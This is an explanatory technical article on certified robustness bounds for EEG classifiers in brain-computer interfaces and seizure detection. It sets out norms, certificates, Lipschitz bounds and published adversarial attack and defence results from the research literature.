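# Certified robustness bounds for EEG classifiers and how loose they are in practice

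## What does a certified robustness bound promise about an EEG classifier?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG classifier is a program that assigns a short stretch of such a recording to one of a few classes, for example "seizure" or "no seizure". *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the main uses: sleep staging, seizure detection, fatigue warnings for drivers, emotion recognition, control of devices by thought and rehabilitation after a stroke. The signal is hard to classify because muscles, eye blinks, the heartbeat and nearby electrical equipment all contribute to it, and because the same stimulus evokes different responses in different people.

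Many kinds of classifiers also have a weakness that an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal. A tiny change to the input, designed for that classifier, can flip the predicted class. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. A search that finds one shows that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but if the search fails, a better one might still succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defense works against known attacks, then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

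A certified robustness bound is a proof that no change below a stated size, including changes nobody has tested, can alter the classifier's decision on a given input. Its usefulness depends on where in the system the change enters, how one measures the change's size, and what the proof establishes about the output.

### One segment, from scalp to command

*EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) divides a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain signals into commands, into five stages: data collection, signal processing, feature extraction, classification and feedback to the user. Suppose a user spends four seconds imagining a movement of the left hand. An amplifier measures the voltage at each electrode against a reference electrode, filters it and converts it into numbers at a fixed rate. *Dataset IIIa*, which the Berlin Brain-Computer Interface (BBCI) group published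 for a competition, used a typical arrangement. The reference electrode was on the left mastoid (the bone behind the ear) and the ground was on the right one. The amplifier took 250 samples a second and applied a band-pass filter from 1 to 50 Hz and a notch filter to suppress mains hum. For BBCI's *Data set IVa*, the amplifiers passed frequencies from 0.05 to 200 Hz and stored each value with 16 bits, to an accuracy of 0.1 microvolt.

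Software then usually filters the signal again, keeping the frequencies that matter for the task. It re-references the channels by subtracting a chosen signal, such as the average of the two earlobe signals, from each one. It may also lower the sampling rate; Lawhern and colleagues went from 512 to 128 samples a second in one of their data sets. It then cuts the recording into segments, each a table of numbers with one row per electrode and one column per time step. Many pipelines finish by standardizing each segment, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the values are no longer in units of voltage.

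The classifier computes a score for each class from the segment and returns the class with the highest score. A controller turns that class into a command. In the stroke rehabilitation systems that Zhou and colleagues describe, the command drives a robotic device that moves the patient's paralyzed limb, so a misclassified segment causes the wrong movement.

A certificate for the classifier covers only the step from the prepared segment to the class. In *When Certificates Fail*, an audit of EEG classifiers, Bindra (2026) added simulated sensor faults after standardization. Bindra concedes that real noise enters earlier and interacts with the filtering and re-referencing that follow.

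### The classifiers and the recordings

Most of the evidence concerns small classifiers such as EEGNet, a convolutional neural network, which slides short learned filters along its input. Its first layer learns a handful of temporal filters, by default half a second long, which act much like band-pass filters. For each of them, the next layer learns spatial filters, which are weighted sums over all electrodes. A second block condenses each resulting signal over half a second and mixes the results, and a final layer produces one score per class. Other layers in between rescale and average the signal and apply a smooth nonlinear function, the exponential linear unit (ELU). On a four-class movement task, the version with eight temporal filters and two spatial filters for each has 1,716 trainable parameters, compared with 152,219 for a general-purpose network that Lawhern and colleagues used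 for comparison. Small networks are easier to verify exactly because the computation required grows with the number of neurons.

The older pipelines compute their features by a fixed procedure. Imagined hand movement weakens the rhythms at 8–12 Hz and 18–26 Hz over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head, and the variance of a band-pass filtered signal measures the strength of a rhythm. Common spatial patterns (CSP) therefore finds weighted sums of electrodes whose variance differs as much as possible between classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then uses the logarithms of these variances to separate the classes with flat boundaries. Filter-bank CSP (FBCSP) repeats CSP in several frequency bands. In Bindra's audit, CSP+LDA uses 16 features from a single band, 8 to 30 Hz, and FBCSP+LDA uses 128 features from eight bands between 4 and 38 Hz. These methods have also been used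 in practice. *Design Considerations for Long Term Non-invasive Brain Computer Interface Training* reports on a BCI with FBCSP features for a tetraplegic competitor in the CYBATHLON, a contest for users of assistive technology.

Two public data sets recur. One is BCI Competition IV 2a, which holds recordings of motor imagery, movements that people imagine without making. *BCI Competition 2008–Graz data set A*, by Brunner, Leeb and Müller-Putz, describes nine subjects who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue on cue, in two sessions on different days. Each session has six runs of 48 trials, 288 in total. NEMAR's catalog entry, *BNCI 2014-001 Motor Imagery dataset*, lists 22 EEG channels, 250 samples a second and a trial interval of four seconds, so a full trial is a table of 22 by 1,000 numbers.

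The other data set, CHB-MIT, concerns seizures. *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010) describes 22 pediatric patients with intractable seizures. A hospital withdrew their medication and monitored them for up to several days to characterize the seizures and assess whether the patients were candidates for surgery. Annotations mark the beginning and end of 182 seizures. According to PhysioNet, which hosts the recordings, they were sampled 256 times a second, and most files contain 23 signals.

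Accuracy on the motor imagery task is modest even without an attacker. Bindra trained on each subject's first session and tested on the second. Mean accuracy was 59.4% for EEGNet, 58.6% for CSP+LDA and 61.7% for FBCSP+LDA, compared with 25% for guessing. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues reached about 68% with their own version of FBCSP in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017).

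### Measuring a change

Write the segment as a vector x with n numbers, one for each channel and time step, and the perturbation as a vector δ of the same length. The classifier then receives x + δ. A norm reduces δ to a single number, its size. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, survey the four in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed entries and the ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute values. The two that matter most for EEG are

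- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the root of the summed squares over all samples, and
- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change at any one sample.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size considered, and it has meaning only when the norm is specified. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lets an attacker shift every sample of every channel by 0.25 at once, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 lets the attacker shift a single sample of one channel by that amount only if everything else stays unchanged.

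The two are related by a simple inequality. If no entry of δ exceeds ε, the sum of squares is at most nε², so

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

A full trial of BCI Competition IV 2a has 22 channels × 1,000 time samples = 22,000 inputs, and √22,000 is about 148. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 therefore allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.25 × 148, or about 37. A proof for all perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.25 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.25 / 148, or about 0.0017.

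| Segment | Inputs | Largest ℓ2 size within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 | ℓ∞ budget that an ℓ2 proof at 0.25 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCI IV 2a, full four-second trial | 22,000 | 37.1 | 0.0017 |
| BCI IV 2a, two seconds at 128 Hz, as Lawhern and colleagues cut it | 5,632 | 18.8 | 0.0033 |
| CHB-MIT, one second of 23 channels | 5,888 | 19.2 | 0.0033 |

A segment standardized to mean 0 and variance 1 has an ℓ2 norm of √n, about 148 for the full trial. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 can therefore have an ℓ2 norm a quarter as large as the signal's, while an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.25 is less than 0.2% of the signal's norm.

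Some papers omit information needed for the conversion. Bindra specifies the ℓ2 norm for the audit's random perturbations but gives no norm for its main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches step by step for a damaging perturbation within the budget. Bindra also omits the segment length. The audit's EEGNet has 2,484 parameters, which is consistent with segments of about 512 time steps if the network uses the default filter lengths. The network would then have 11,264 inputs, and the ℓ2 equivalent of an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 would drop from 37 to about 27.

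### What a certificate proves

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to x. A certificate at budget ε is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The certificate covers any change to the prepared segment smaller than ε, whether it comes from an attack, a loose electrode or a passing tram. The certified radius of x is the largest budget ε for which a method can prove that the predicted class stays the same. It is at most the true distance from x to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

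The proof applies to one segment, so the next four seconds of the same recording need a separate certificate, as does the same movement imagined on another day. Methods differ greatly in how fast they compute a certificate. The networks that Brau and colleagues discuss produce a radius with every prediction using almost no extra computation, whereas exact verification can be far too slow for use during a session.

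A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a detector misses a seizure, a certificate for that segment guarantees that it also misses the seizure everywhere in the neighborhood. A program that outputs "left hand" for every input has an unlimited certified radius on every segment, yet it is useless. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require some access to the true answer while the classifier is running, which no current approach has. For motor imagery, even the recorded answer is indirect, because it is the cue on the screen and nobody can check what the subject actually imagined.

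A weaker kind of proof is easy to confuse with a certificate. Call the vector of class scores F(x). An output-movement bound states only that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ B for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Whether the output-movement bound B guarantees that the predicted class stays the same depends on the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose that B is 3 and that a segment of left-hand imagery scores 2.0 for "left hand" and 1.5 for "right hand", a margin of 0.5. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3 moves the scores a Euclidean distance of 0.42. The predicted class changes to "right hand", even though the movement is well within the bound. To rule out such a flip, B would have to be smaller than 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35, because the two scores can move toward each other at the same time.

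Bindra's audit centers on the gap between the two statements. The output-movement check passed for all nine subjects at every budget, but the margin condition certified none of EEGNet's predictions at any budget above zero. The paper describes the output-movement check as a certificate that passes while accuracy collapses. Under the definition used here, that check does not certify the predicted class, so the collapse is not evidence against certificates that do.

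### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if, whenever it certifies a segment, no perturbation within the budget changes the class. It is complete if it certifies every segment that is robust in this sense. Unsoundness is the more serious failure because it gives false assurance. A sound but incomplete method sometimes returns "unknown" for a robust segment, which is a nuisance, possibly a large one, but the certificates it does issue are still valid.

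Complete verification can be slow because deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard, even for networks built from the simplest common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). In the worst case, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off among soundness, completeness and an answer in reasonable time, and find that recent methods mostly give up completeness. These methods use conservative approximations whose errors add up from layer to layer, so a verifier may finish quickly but certify nothing. For EEGNet, there is a further obstacle to exact verification, since the standard exact encodings need a piecewise linear network and EEGNet's ELU is not piecewise linear.

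A bound that is sound for exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs on the device, because computers round. Only a few of the 39 works in Meng and colleagues' survey take rounding into account.

Certificates come from three families of method:

- Lipschitz bounds limit how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input, and compare that limit with the margin.
- Formal verification computes a set that contains every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs, exactly or as an over-approximation that also includes outputs the network cannot produce, and checks whether the predicted class wins throughout that set.
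- Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the segment, and a clear enough majority gives a certificate that holds with high statistical confidence.

### From single certificates to certified accuracy

Papers usually summarize many certificates in one figure. Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test segments that the classifier gets right and for which the method proves that the prediction cannot change:

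certified accuracy(ε) = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and r(xᵢ) ≥ ε) / N,

where yᵢ is the true class of segment i, r(xᵢ) its certified radius and N the number of test segments. The requirement of a correct answer disposes of the program that always says "left hand": on four equally frequent classes its certified accuracy is 25% at every budget. It also puts a ceiling on every method. A version of EEGNet that is right 59.4% of the time cannot have a certified accuracy above 59.4%, however good the proof.

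True robust accuracy is the share of segments that the classifier gets right and that really are robust at budget ε, whether or not anyone can prove it. Accuracy under attack is the share still classified correctly after a specific attack has done its work. With a sound method and an attack that respects the budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The first inequality holds because a sound method certifies only robust segments. The second holds because, by definition, no perturbation within the budget flips a correctly classified robust segment, so every such segment survives any attack. Some non-robust segments may also survive, though a better attack would have flipped them.

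A method's looseness is the classifier's true robust accuracy minus the accuracy the method certifies. True robust accuracy usually can't be computed, but it lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier gets 180 of the 288 trials in one session right. An attack flips 72 of these and leaves 108, so accuracy under attack is 37.5%. A method certifies 36 trials, or 12.5%, which leaves 72 with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The method's looseness is 25 percentage points if all 72 are robust, and zero if the attack was weak and a stronger one could flip them all. The two accuracies alone don't determine where in that range it falls. Tighter proofs raise certified accuracy, stronger attacks lower accuracy under attack, and a complete verifier settles every trial on which it finishes.

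The comparison requires that all the figures refer to the same classifier, segments, norm and budget. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote, so attacking the underlying network reveals little about how loose that certificate is. If the norms differ, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy even when both figures are correct. On a full motor imagery trial, for example, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 may use perturbations almost 150 times as large, in ℓ2 norm, as the largest that an ℓ2 certificate at 0.25 covers.

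## How small a change is known to fool EEG classifiers?

Successful attacks set an upper limit on the robustness that any sound method can certify. The attacks in this section are digital, meaning that the attacker alters the digitized signal before it reaches the classifier. Producing the same change at the electrodes is a separate problem. None of these attacks alters the training data, as a backdoor attack would.

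### The first attacks on convolutional networks

Zhang and Wu (2019) describe *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* as the first study of such attacks. They assumed that an intruder inserts a "jamming module" between signal processing and the classifier. Many BCIs have a place to insert one because they transmit the processed signal to a computer, a phone or the cloud.

The module used a version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A network learns by lowering a loss J, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. The gradient of J with respect to the input tells, for each sample in the segment, whether raising that sample would raise or lower the loss. FGSM shifts every sample by ε in the damaging direction, all in one step:

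x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The usual version needs the true class y, which an intruder may not know. Zhang and Wu used the classifier's own prediction instead.

Zhang and Wu tested three tasks: motor imagery on BCI Competition IV 2a, detection of the P300 (a voltage peak roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare stimulus the person is watching for), and detection of the brain's response to feedback that signals an error. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 for motor imagery and 0.1 for the other two, in the units of the preprocessed input. Those units differ because Zhang and Wu standardized the motor imagery signal over a moving window but only subtracted the mean from the P300 signal and divided by 10.

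White-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the network, cut EEGNet's accuracy from 67.05% to 15.61% on motor imagery, from 81.68% to 19.47% on the P300 and from 77.02% to 23.53% on error responses. Motor imagery accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing because the perturbation pushes segments toward wrong classes. Random noise that moved every sample up or down by the same 0.05 left accuracy at 65.52%.

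A linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ shows why adversarial and random perturbations differ so much in effect. If every sample moves by ε in the damaging direction, the contributions add up and the score changes by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). When all the weights have the same size, the first change is √n times the second, or 75 times for a two-second segment with 5,632 inputs.

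Attackers who know less about the target do less damage, though sometimes only slightly less. In one experiment, the attacker knew only the training data and used it to train a substitute network for computing the perturbations. EEGNet's motor imagery accuracy fell to 23.37% when the substitute was also an EEGNet, and to 46.84% when the substitute was DeepCNN, a larger network. In another experiment, the attacker could only observe the target's outputs and trained a substitute on them. The accuracy of an EEGNet trained on several subjects together fell from 56.03% to 23.52%, whereas that of a DeepCNN started at 52.22% and never fell below 43.84%.

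### Patterns computed in advance

FGSM needs the complete segment before it can compute a perturbation, and by then a live system may already have classified the segment. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is one fixed pattern that works across segments. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2019) presents such patterns for three convolutional networks, some designed to cause any error and others to force a chosen class. The patterns also transferred between models. A certificate covers a universal perturbation if it is within the certificate's budget.

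Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, applied the idea to spellers, which let people type by looking at characters on a screen. They attacked the classical pipelines that most practical spellers used, rather than neural networks. The attacker knew the pipeline and had some earlier recordings of the same user. The attack worked best when the attacker also knew exactly when each stimulus appeared.

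A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a six-by-six grid of characters and detects which row and column evoke a P300. With 15 repetitions per character, the attack lowered one subject's accuracy from 91% to 4.0%, and the speller typed the attacker's chosen character 95.0% of the time. For the other subject, accuracy fell from 93% to 4.9%, and the speller typed the attacker's character 90.7% of the time.

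Zhang and colleagues measured the perturbation by its signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. On the usual definition this is

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂),

an ℓ2 measure relative to the signal. Over a whole trial the ratio was 25.9 dB for the first subject and 30.5 dB for the second, which puts the perturbation at about 5% and 3% of the signal's norm. Gaussian noise of the same energy changed almost nothing.

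The other speller relies on steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEP). Each of 40 characters flickers at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and the speller identifies the chosen character by the matching rhythm in the EEG. Zhang and colleagues tested perturbations at about 25 dB on eight of 35 subjects, the ones for whom the speller worked best. For six of them, the attacker could force a chosen character 70% to 100% of the time. The speller's accuracy for one of these six fell from 90% to 3%. For another subject, accuracy fell only from 90% to 78%, and the attacker's character appeared 17% of the time. A timing delay quickly weakened the P300 attack but had fairly little effect on the SSVEP attack.

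### Smaller budgets and stronger searches

Current evaluations mostly use PGD, as Bindra's audit did. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α in the direction FGSM would choose, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y))).

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Proj takes any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value and sets it back to the limit. Starting the search from several random points makes it less likely to miss a damaging perturbation.

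Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked EEGNet on BCI Competition IV 2a using PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, accuracy dropped from 57.39% to 22.83%. Zhang and Wu used a budget ten times as large on the same recordings, with a similar moving-window standardization. On a channel with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the 0.005 budget would allow a change of 0.05 microvolts.

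This result also limits ℓ2 certificates. Each 4.5-second segment has 22 × 1,125 = 24,750 inputs, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.005 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.005 × √24,750, or about 0.79. An ℓ2 budget of 0.79 therefore includes every perturbation that PGD tried, and no sound method can certify more than 22.83% of the test segments for these networks at that budget.

Vulnerability depends on the architecture. ShallowConvNet, which starts at almost the same accuracy, 57.73%, still scored 42.39% under the same attack. Compressing EEGNet did not help. It scored 22.57% under attack after conversion to 8-bit numbers and 23.60% after the removal of half its weights. Removing 70% of the weights gave the best score of all the EEGNet versions, 24.01%, but only because that network was already close to guessing, with 25.96% on unaltered segments.

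Keeping the details of an EEG classifier secret does not always protect it. Developers now often build these classifiers on public foundation encoders, which are large networks pre-trained on many recordings. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) showed in *SW-ProxyCE* that perturbations computed from the public encoder and a few labeled examples also fool private classifiers built on it, without any queries to those classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) used altered copies of stolen recordings to fool several kinds of systems that identify people by their EEG, without knowing how the systems worked.

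### Why a failed attack proves nothing

PGD follows the local slope of the loss, so it can stop at a minor peak and miss a damaging perturbation elsewhere within the budget. The slope can also be close to zero or point in a useless direction. This problem, known as gradient masking, makes a network look robust because the slope no longer leads PGD to damaging perturbations.

Researchers can check for some of these failures. In a pilot test, Rehman and Shafique obtained the same accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 attack steps. Single-step FGSM came within 0.93 percentage points of PGD at every budget, which suggests that the loss is almost linear over these short distances. To look for masking in the 8-bit network, they attacked it with perturbations computed on the original network. Accuracy was 22.78%, nearly the same as with a direct attack. These checks make a weak search less likely, but they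 cannot rule out a stronger attack.

A failed attack can make an EEG classifier look more robust than it is. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing BEAMs*, attacked epilepsy classifiers on the CHB-MIT seizure data with full knowledge of the networks. Some of the classifiers take maps of signal power across the scalp as input, and others take raw EEG. Perturbations designed through the maps succeeded up to 80% of the time against the map-based classifiers but at most 1% of the time against the raw-EEG classifiers. A simple modification of the attack raised the top success rate against the raw-EEG classifiers to 64% without increasing distortion.

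### What the defences gain

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each stage, an attack generates perturbed versions of the training segments, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Its aim is to find parameters θ that minimize the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, measured how adversarial training affects EEGNet on BCI Competition IV 2a. They expressed ℓ∞ budgets as multiples of the signal's standard deviation and tested with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 standard deviations raised accuracy under attack at the same budget from 35.64% to 48.28%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered segments from 60.78% to 55.99%.

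ABAT is meant to avoid that drawback by first making recordings from different sessions more alike. Before adversarial training, it computes each session's average covariance matrix R between channels and multiplies every segment by R^(−1/2), so that the average covariance becomes the identity matrix. With alignment and ordinary training, EEGNet scored 69.79% on unaltered segments and 18.45% under AutoAttack at 0.05. ABAT with a training budget of 0.05 lowered the first figure to 67.48% but raised the second to 53.00%. Training at 0.01 instead raised accuracy on unaltered segments to 73.28%, but accuracy under the same attack was only 36.34%. The benefit varies a great deal. On a task with six imagined movements, ABAT raised DeepCNN's accuracy under attack from 0.01% to just 7.58%.

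Chen and colleagues tested ABAT using AutoAttack with full access to the hardened network, including its trained weights. However, they added the perturbations after alignment and did not test an attacker who alters the recordings from which the system computes R. Adding perturbations after alignment also complicates comparisons with the unaligned network, because R^(−1/2) mixes and rescales the channels, so the same ε allows a different set of changes to the original signal.

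*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) combines adversarial training with federated learning, in which each person's recordings stay on a local device and only network parameters go to a central server. It also perturbs the network's weights during training, and it normalizes signals inside the network with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which held eight segments during testing. On a six-class motor imagery task with unfamiliar test subjects, average accuracy under white-box attacks was 27.75%, compared with 10.28% for ordinary federated training. Accuracy on unaltered segments rose from 35.53% to 41.86%. On a two-class task that resembles P300 detection, average accuracy under attack rose from 67.04% to 75.11%.

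Batch normalization alone raised accuracy under black-box attacks on the motor imagery task from 26.20% to 40.85%, but accuracy was only 12.94% when the attacker knew the network. A black-box test alone would have made it look like a strong defence. Jia and colleagues used five general-purpose attacks, including white-box attacks on the full SAFE network, but none that targeted its normalization. The class of one segment depends on the other seven in its batch, so an attacker might change that class by altering the other segments. A certificate for such a classifier would have to account for the whole batch.

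The evidence that a lightweight network from June 2026 resists attack is much weaker. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, turned the EEG into spectrogram images and reported a drop from 88.21% to 73.02% under FGSM, without stating the budget for that figure. EEGNet dropped from 42.35% to 5.27% in the same comparison. At stated budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their network scored between 99.94% and 100%, well above its accuracy with no attack. They credit the spectrograms, consistent training and the averaging of ten networks. Each of the ten trained on a different nine-tenths of the data, so if the test used the same data, nine of the ten had already seen each test segment. The attacker knew the network's parameters, but the paper reports no PGD results, and withstanding a single-step attack like FGSM is weak evidence that a network is robust.

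### Why these gains are not certificates

Adversarial training approximates the maximum in its formula with the worst perturbation that FGSM or PGD finds, and the evaluation also relies on a search. ABAT's 53.00% is therefore only an upper limit on what a sound method could certify, and the certified figure might be as low as zero. Adversarial training may well make a network easier to certify, for example by widening its logit margins, but only a proof can establish by how much.

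Even accuracies under attack are hard to compare across papers. Without alignment or adversarial training, Chen and colleagues' EEGNet was 35.64% accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. On the same data set, Rehman and Shafique's EEGNet was 22.83% accurate at half that budget. The two groups filtered and scaled the data differently, and trained their models differently. In the table, "SD" means the signal's standard deviation, and the last column marks the rows that can be compared directly.

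| Source | Classifier and task | Attack | Budget | Accuracy before → after | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | EEGNet, motor imagery | FGSM | ℓ∞ 0.05, standardized input | 67.05% → 15.61% | No: scaling and data preparation differ |
| Zhang and Wu | EEGNet, P300 | FGSM | ℓ∞ 0.1, input divided by 10 | 81.68% → 19.47% | No: scaling differs |
| Zhang and colleagues | P300 speller, first subject | Fixed pattern | 25.9 dB | 91% → 4.0% | No: relative ℓ2 measure |
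| Rehman and Shafique | EEGNet, motor imagery | PGD | ℓ∞ 0.005, standardized input | 57.39% → 22.83% | No: scaling and data preparation differ |
| Chen and colleagues | EEGNet, aligned, ordinary training | AutoAttack | ℓ∞ 0.05 SD | 69.79% → 18.45% | Yes, with ABAT |
| Chen and colleagues | EEGNet, ABAT | AutoAttack | ℓ∞ 0.05 SD | 67.48% → 53.00% | Yes, with aligned ordinary training |
| Jia and colleagues | EEGNet, ordinary federated training | White-box average | ℓ∞ 0.01–0.05 SD | 35.53% → 10.28% | Yes, with SAFE |
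| Jia and colleagues | EEGNet, SAFE | White-box average | ℓ∞ 0.01–0.05 SD | 41.86% → 27.75% | Yes, with ordinary federated training |
| Chowdhury and Hossain | Lightweight network, spectrograms | FGSM | ℓ∞, size not stated | 88.21% → 73.02% | No: image input, unknown budget |

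## How does a Lipschitz bound yield a certificate, and why is it loose?

Dividing a segment's logit margin by the Lipschitz bound and a constant factor gives a certified radius. It is hard to find a valid bound that is small enough for the radius to be useful.

### From a slope to a radius

The function F, which turns a segment into a vector of class scores, is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

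The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F, and any larger number is an upper bound on it. The condition applies to the scores rather than the predicted class because the class changes abruptly at the decision boundary, where no finite L could satisfy the condition.

A perturbation δ of size at most ε moves the scores by at most Lε. So far this is only an output-movement bound. To turn it into a certificate, let y be the predicted class, j any other class and Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) the movement of the scores. The gap between the two classes changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. That is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The length of this vector is √(1² + (−1)²) = √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

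|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ε.

If M(x) is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, no other class can catch up while

M(x) > √2 · L · ε, which gives a certified radius of r(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L).

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) use the condition in this form in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* and credit it to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). A two-class network with a single score F(x) whose sign decides the class does not need the factor √2. Its radius is |F(x)| / L, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt*. In Brau and colleagues' general version, the factor depends on the norm. It is 2 for ℓ∞, provided that L is also defined with the ℓ∞ norm for both the input and the scores.

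### Multiplying the layers

A network is a chain of layers, and each can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its own Lipschitz constant. The product of these constants is therefore a valid bound for the whole chain:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

A dense layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm.

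A convolution is linear too, but its matrix is much larger than its short list of weights because the same weights recur at every time step. If the filter wraps around at the ends of the segment, the Fourier transform reduces the convolution to multiplying each frequency by a separate factor. The constant of a single temporal filter is then its gain at the frequency it amplifies most. With several input and output channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single factor, and the constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. If the segment is padded with zeros instead, the constant is at most the filter's peak gain.

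The ℓ2 norm of a filter's weights can understate its Lipschitz constant. At 128 samples a second, a half-second averaging filter has 64 weights of 1/64, and their ℓ2 norm is 1/8. But the filter passes a constant signal at full strength, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Using the norm instead would overstate every certified radius by a factor of eight.

Batch normalization, in its usual form, rescales each channel with a mean μ and variance v that the network stored during training:

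z ↦ γ · (z − μ) / √(v + η) + β,

where γ and β are learned and η is a small number that prevents division by zero. Its constant is the largest value of |γ| / √(v + η) over all channels. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ = 1 has a constant of about 20. This formula does not apply to SAFE, which takes the mean and variance from the current batch.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a convolution and the batch normalization after it can give a needlessly loose bound. Suppose a convolution applies two filters to the same signal, with peak gains of 10 and 0.1, and batch normalization then divides their outputs by 10 and 0.1, respectively. Each step has a constant of about 10, so the product is about 100. Since both steps are linear, an analyst can merge them into one convolution whose filters each have a peak gain of 1. The merged convolution has a constant of at most √2.

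Common activation functions such as ReLU and the standard ELU have slopes between 0 and 1, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. Averaging non-overlapping groups of four samples has a constant of 1/2.

Suppose now that a small network has a convolution with constant 3, a batch normalization with constant 2 and a dense layer with constant 4. The product is L = 24. A segment with a margin of 1.5 has a certified radius of

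1.5 / (√2 × 24) ≈ 0.044.

If a better analysis proved that L = 2 is also valid, the radius would be 1.5 / (√2 × 2) ≈ 0.53, twelve times as large for the same network and segment. Certifying an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 would require a margin of 8.5 under the first bound and 0.71 under the second. On a full motor imagery trial with 22,000 inputs, the two radii cover ℓ∞ budgets of only 0.0003 and 0.0036.

### Where the product loses

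The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's true constant only if the perturbation each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer that triples the first of two numbers and halves the second, followed by a layer that halves the first and doubles the second. Their constants are 3 and 2, so the product is 6. But together the layers multiply the first number by 1.5 and leave the second unchanged, so the true constant is 1.5.

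Nonlinear functions between the layers add to the loss. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example with two neurons:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. Biases have a similar effect in less contrived networks. They determine where each neuron is steep, and so whether the neurons' slopes add up or occur at different inputs, but the product does not depend on them. Kuang and colleagues cite published cases in which the product was too large by a factor of 100, and one in which the factor exceeded 10²⁰.

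The certificate is loose for a second reason, even when L is exact. L is the steepest slope over all inputs, including ones that no electrode would record. At an actual segment, the slope may be smaller because many neurons are in the flat part of their activation function, where a small perturbation hardly changes their output.

A small certified radius can also be accurate. Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on one picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on the picture, but this falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. By the margin condition, any valid L for this network must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103. Even a better proof could not certify the picture beyond 0.07. The other network has a constant of 1 by design, so it has a larger certified radius, about 0.24,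 with a margin of only about 0.34.

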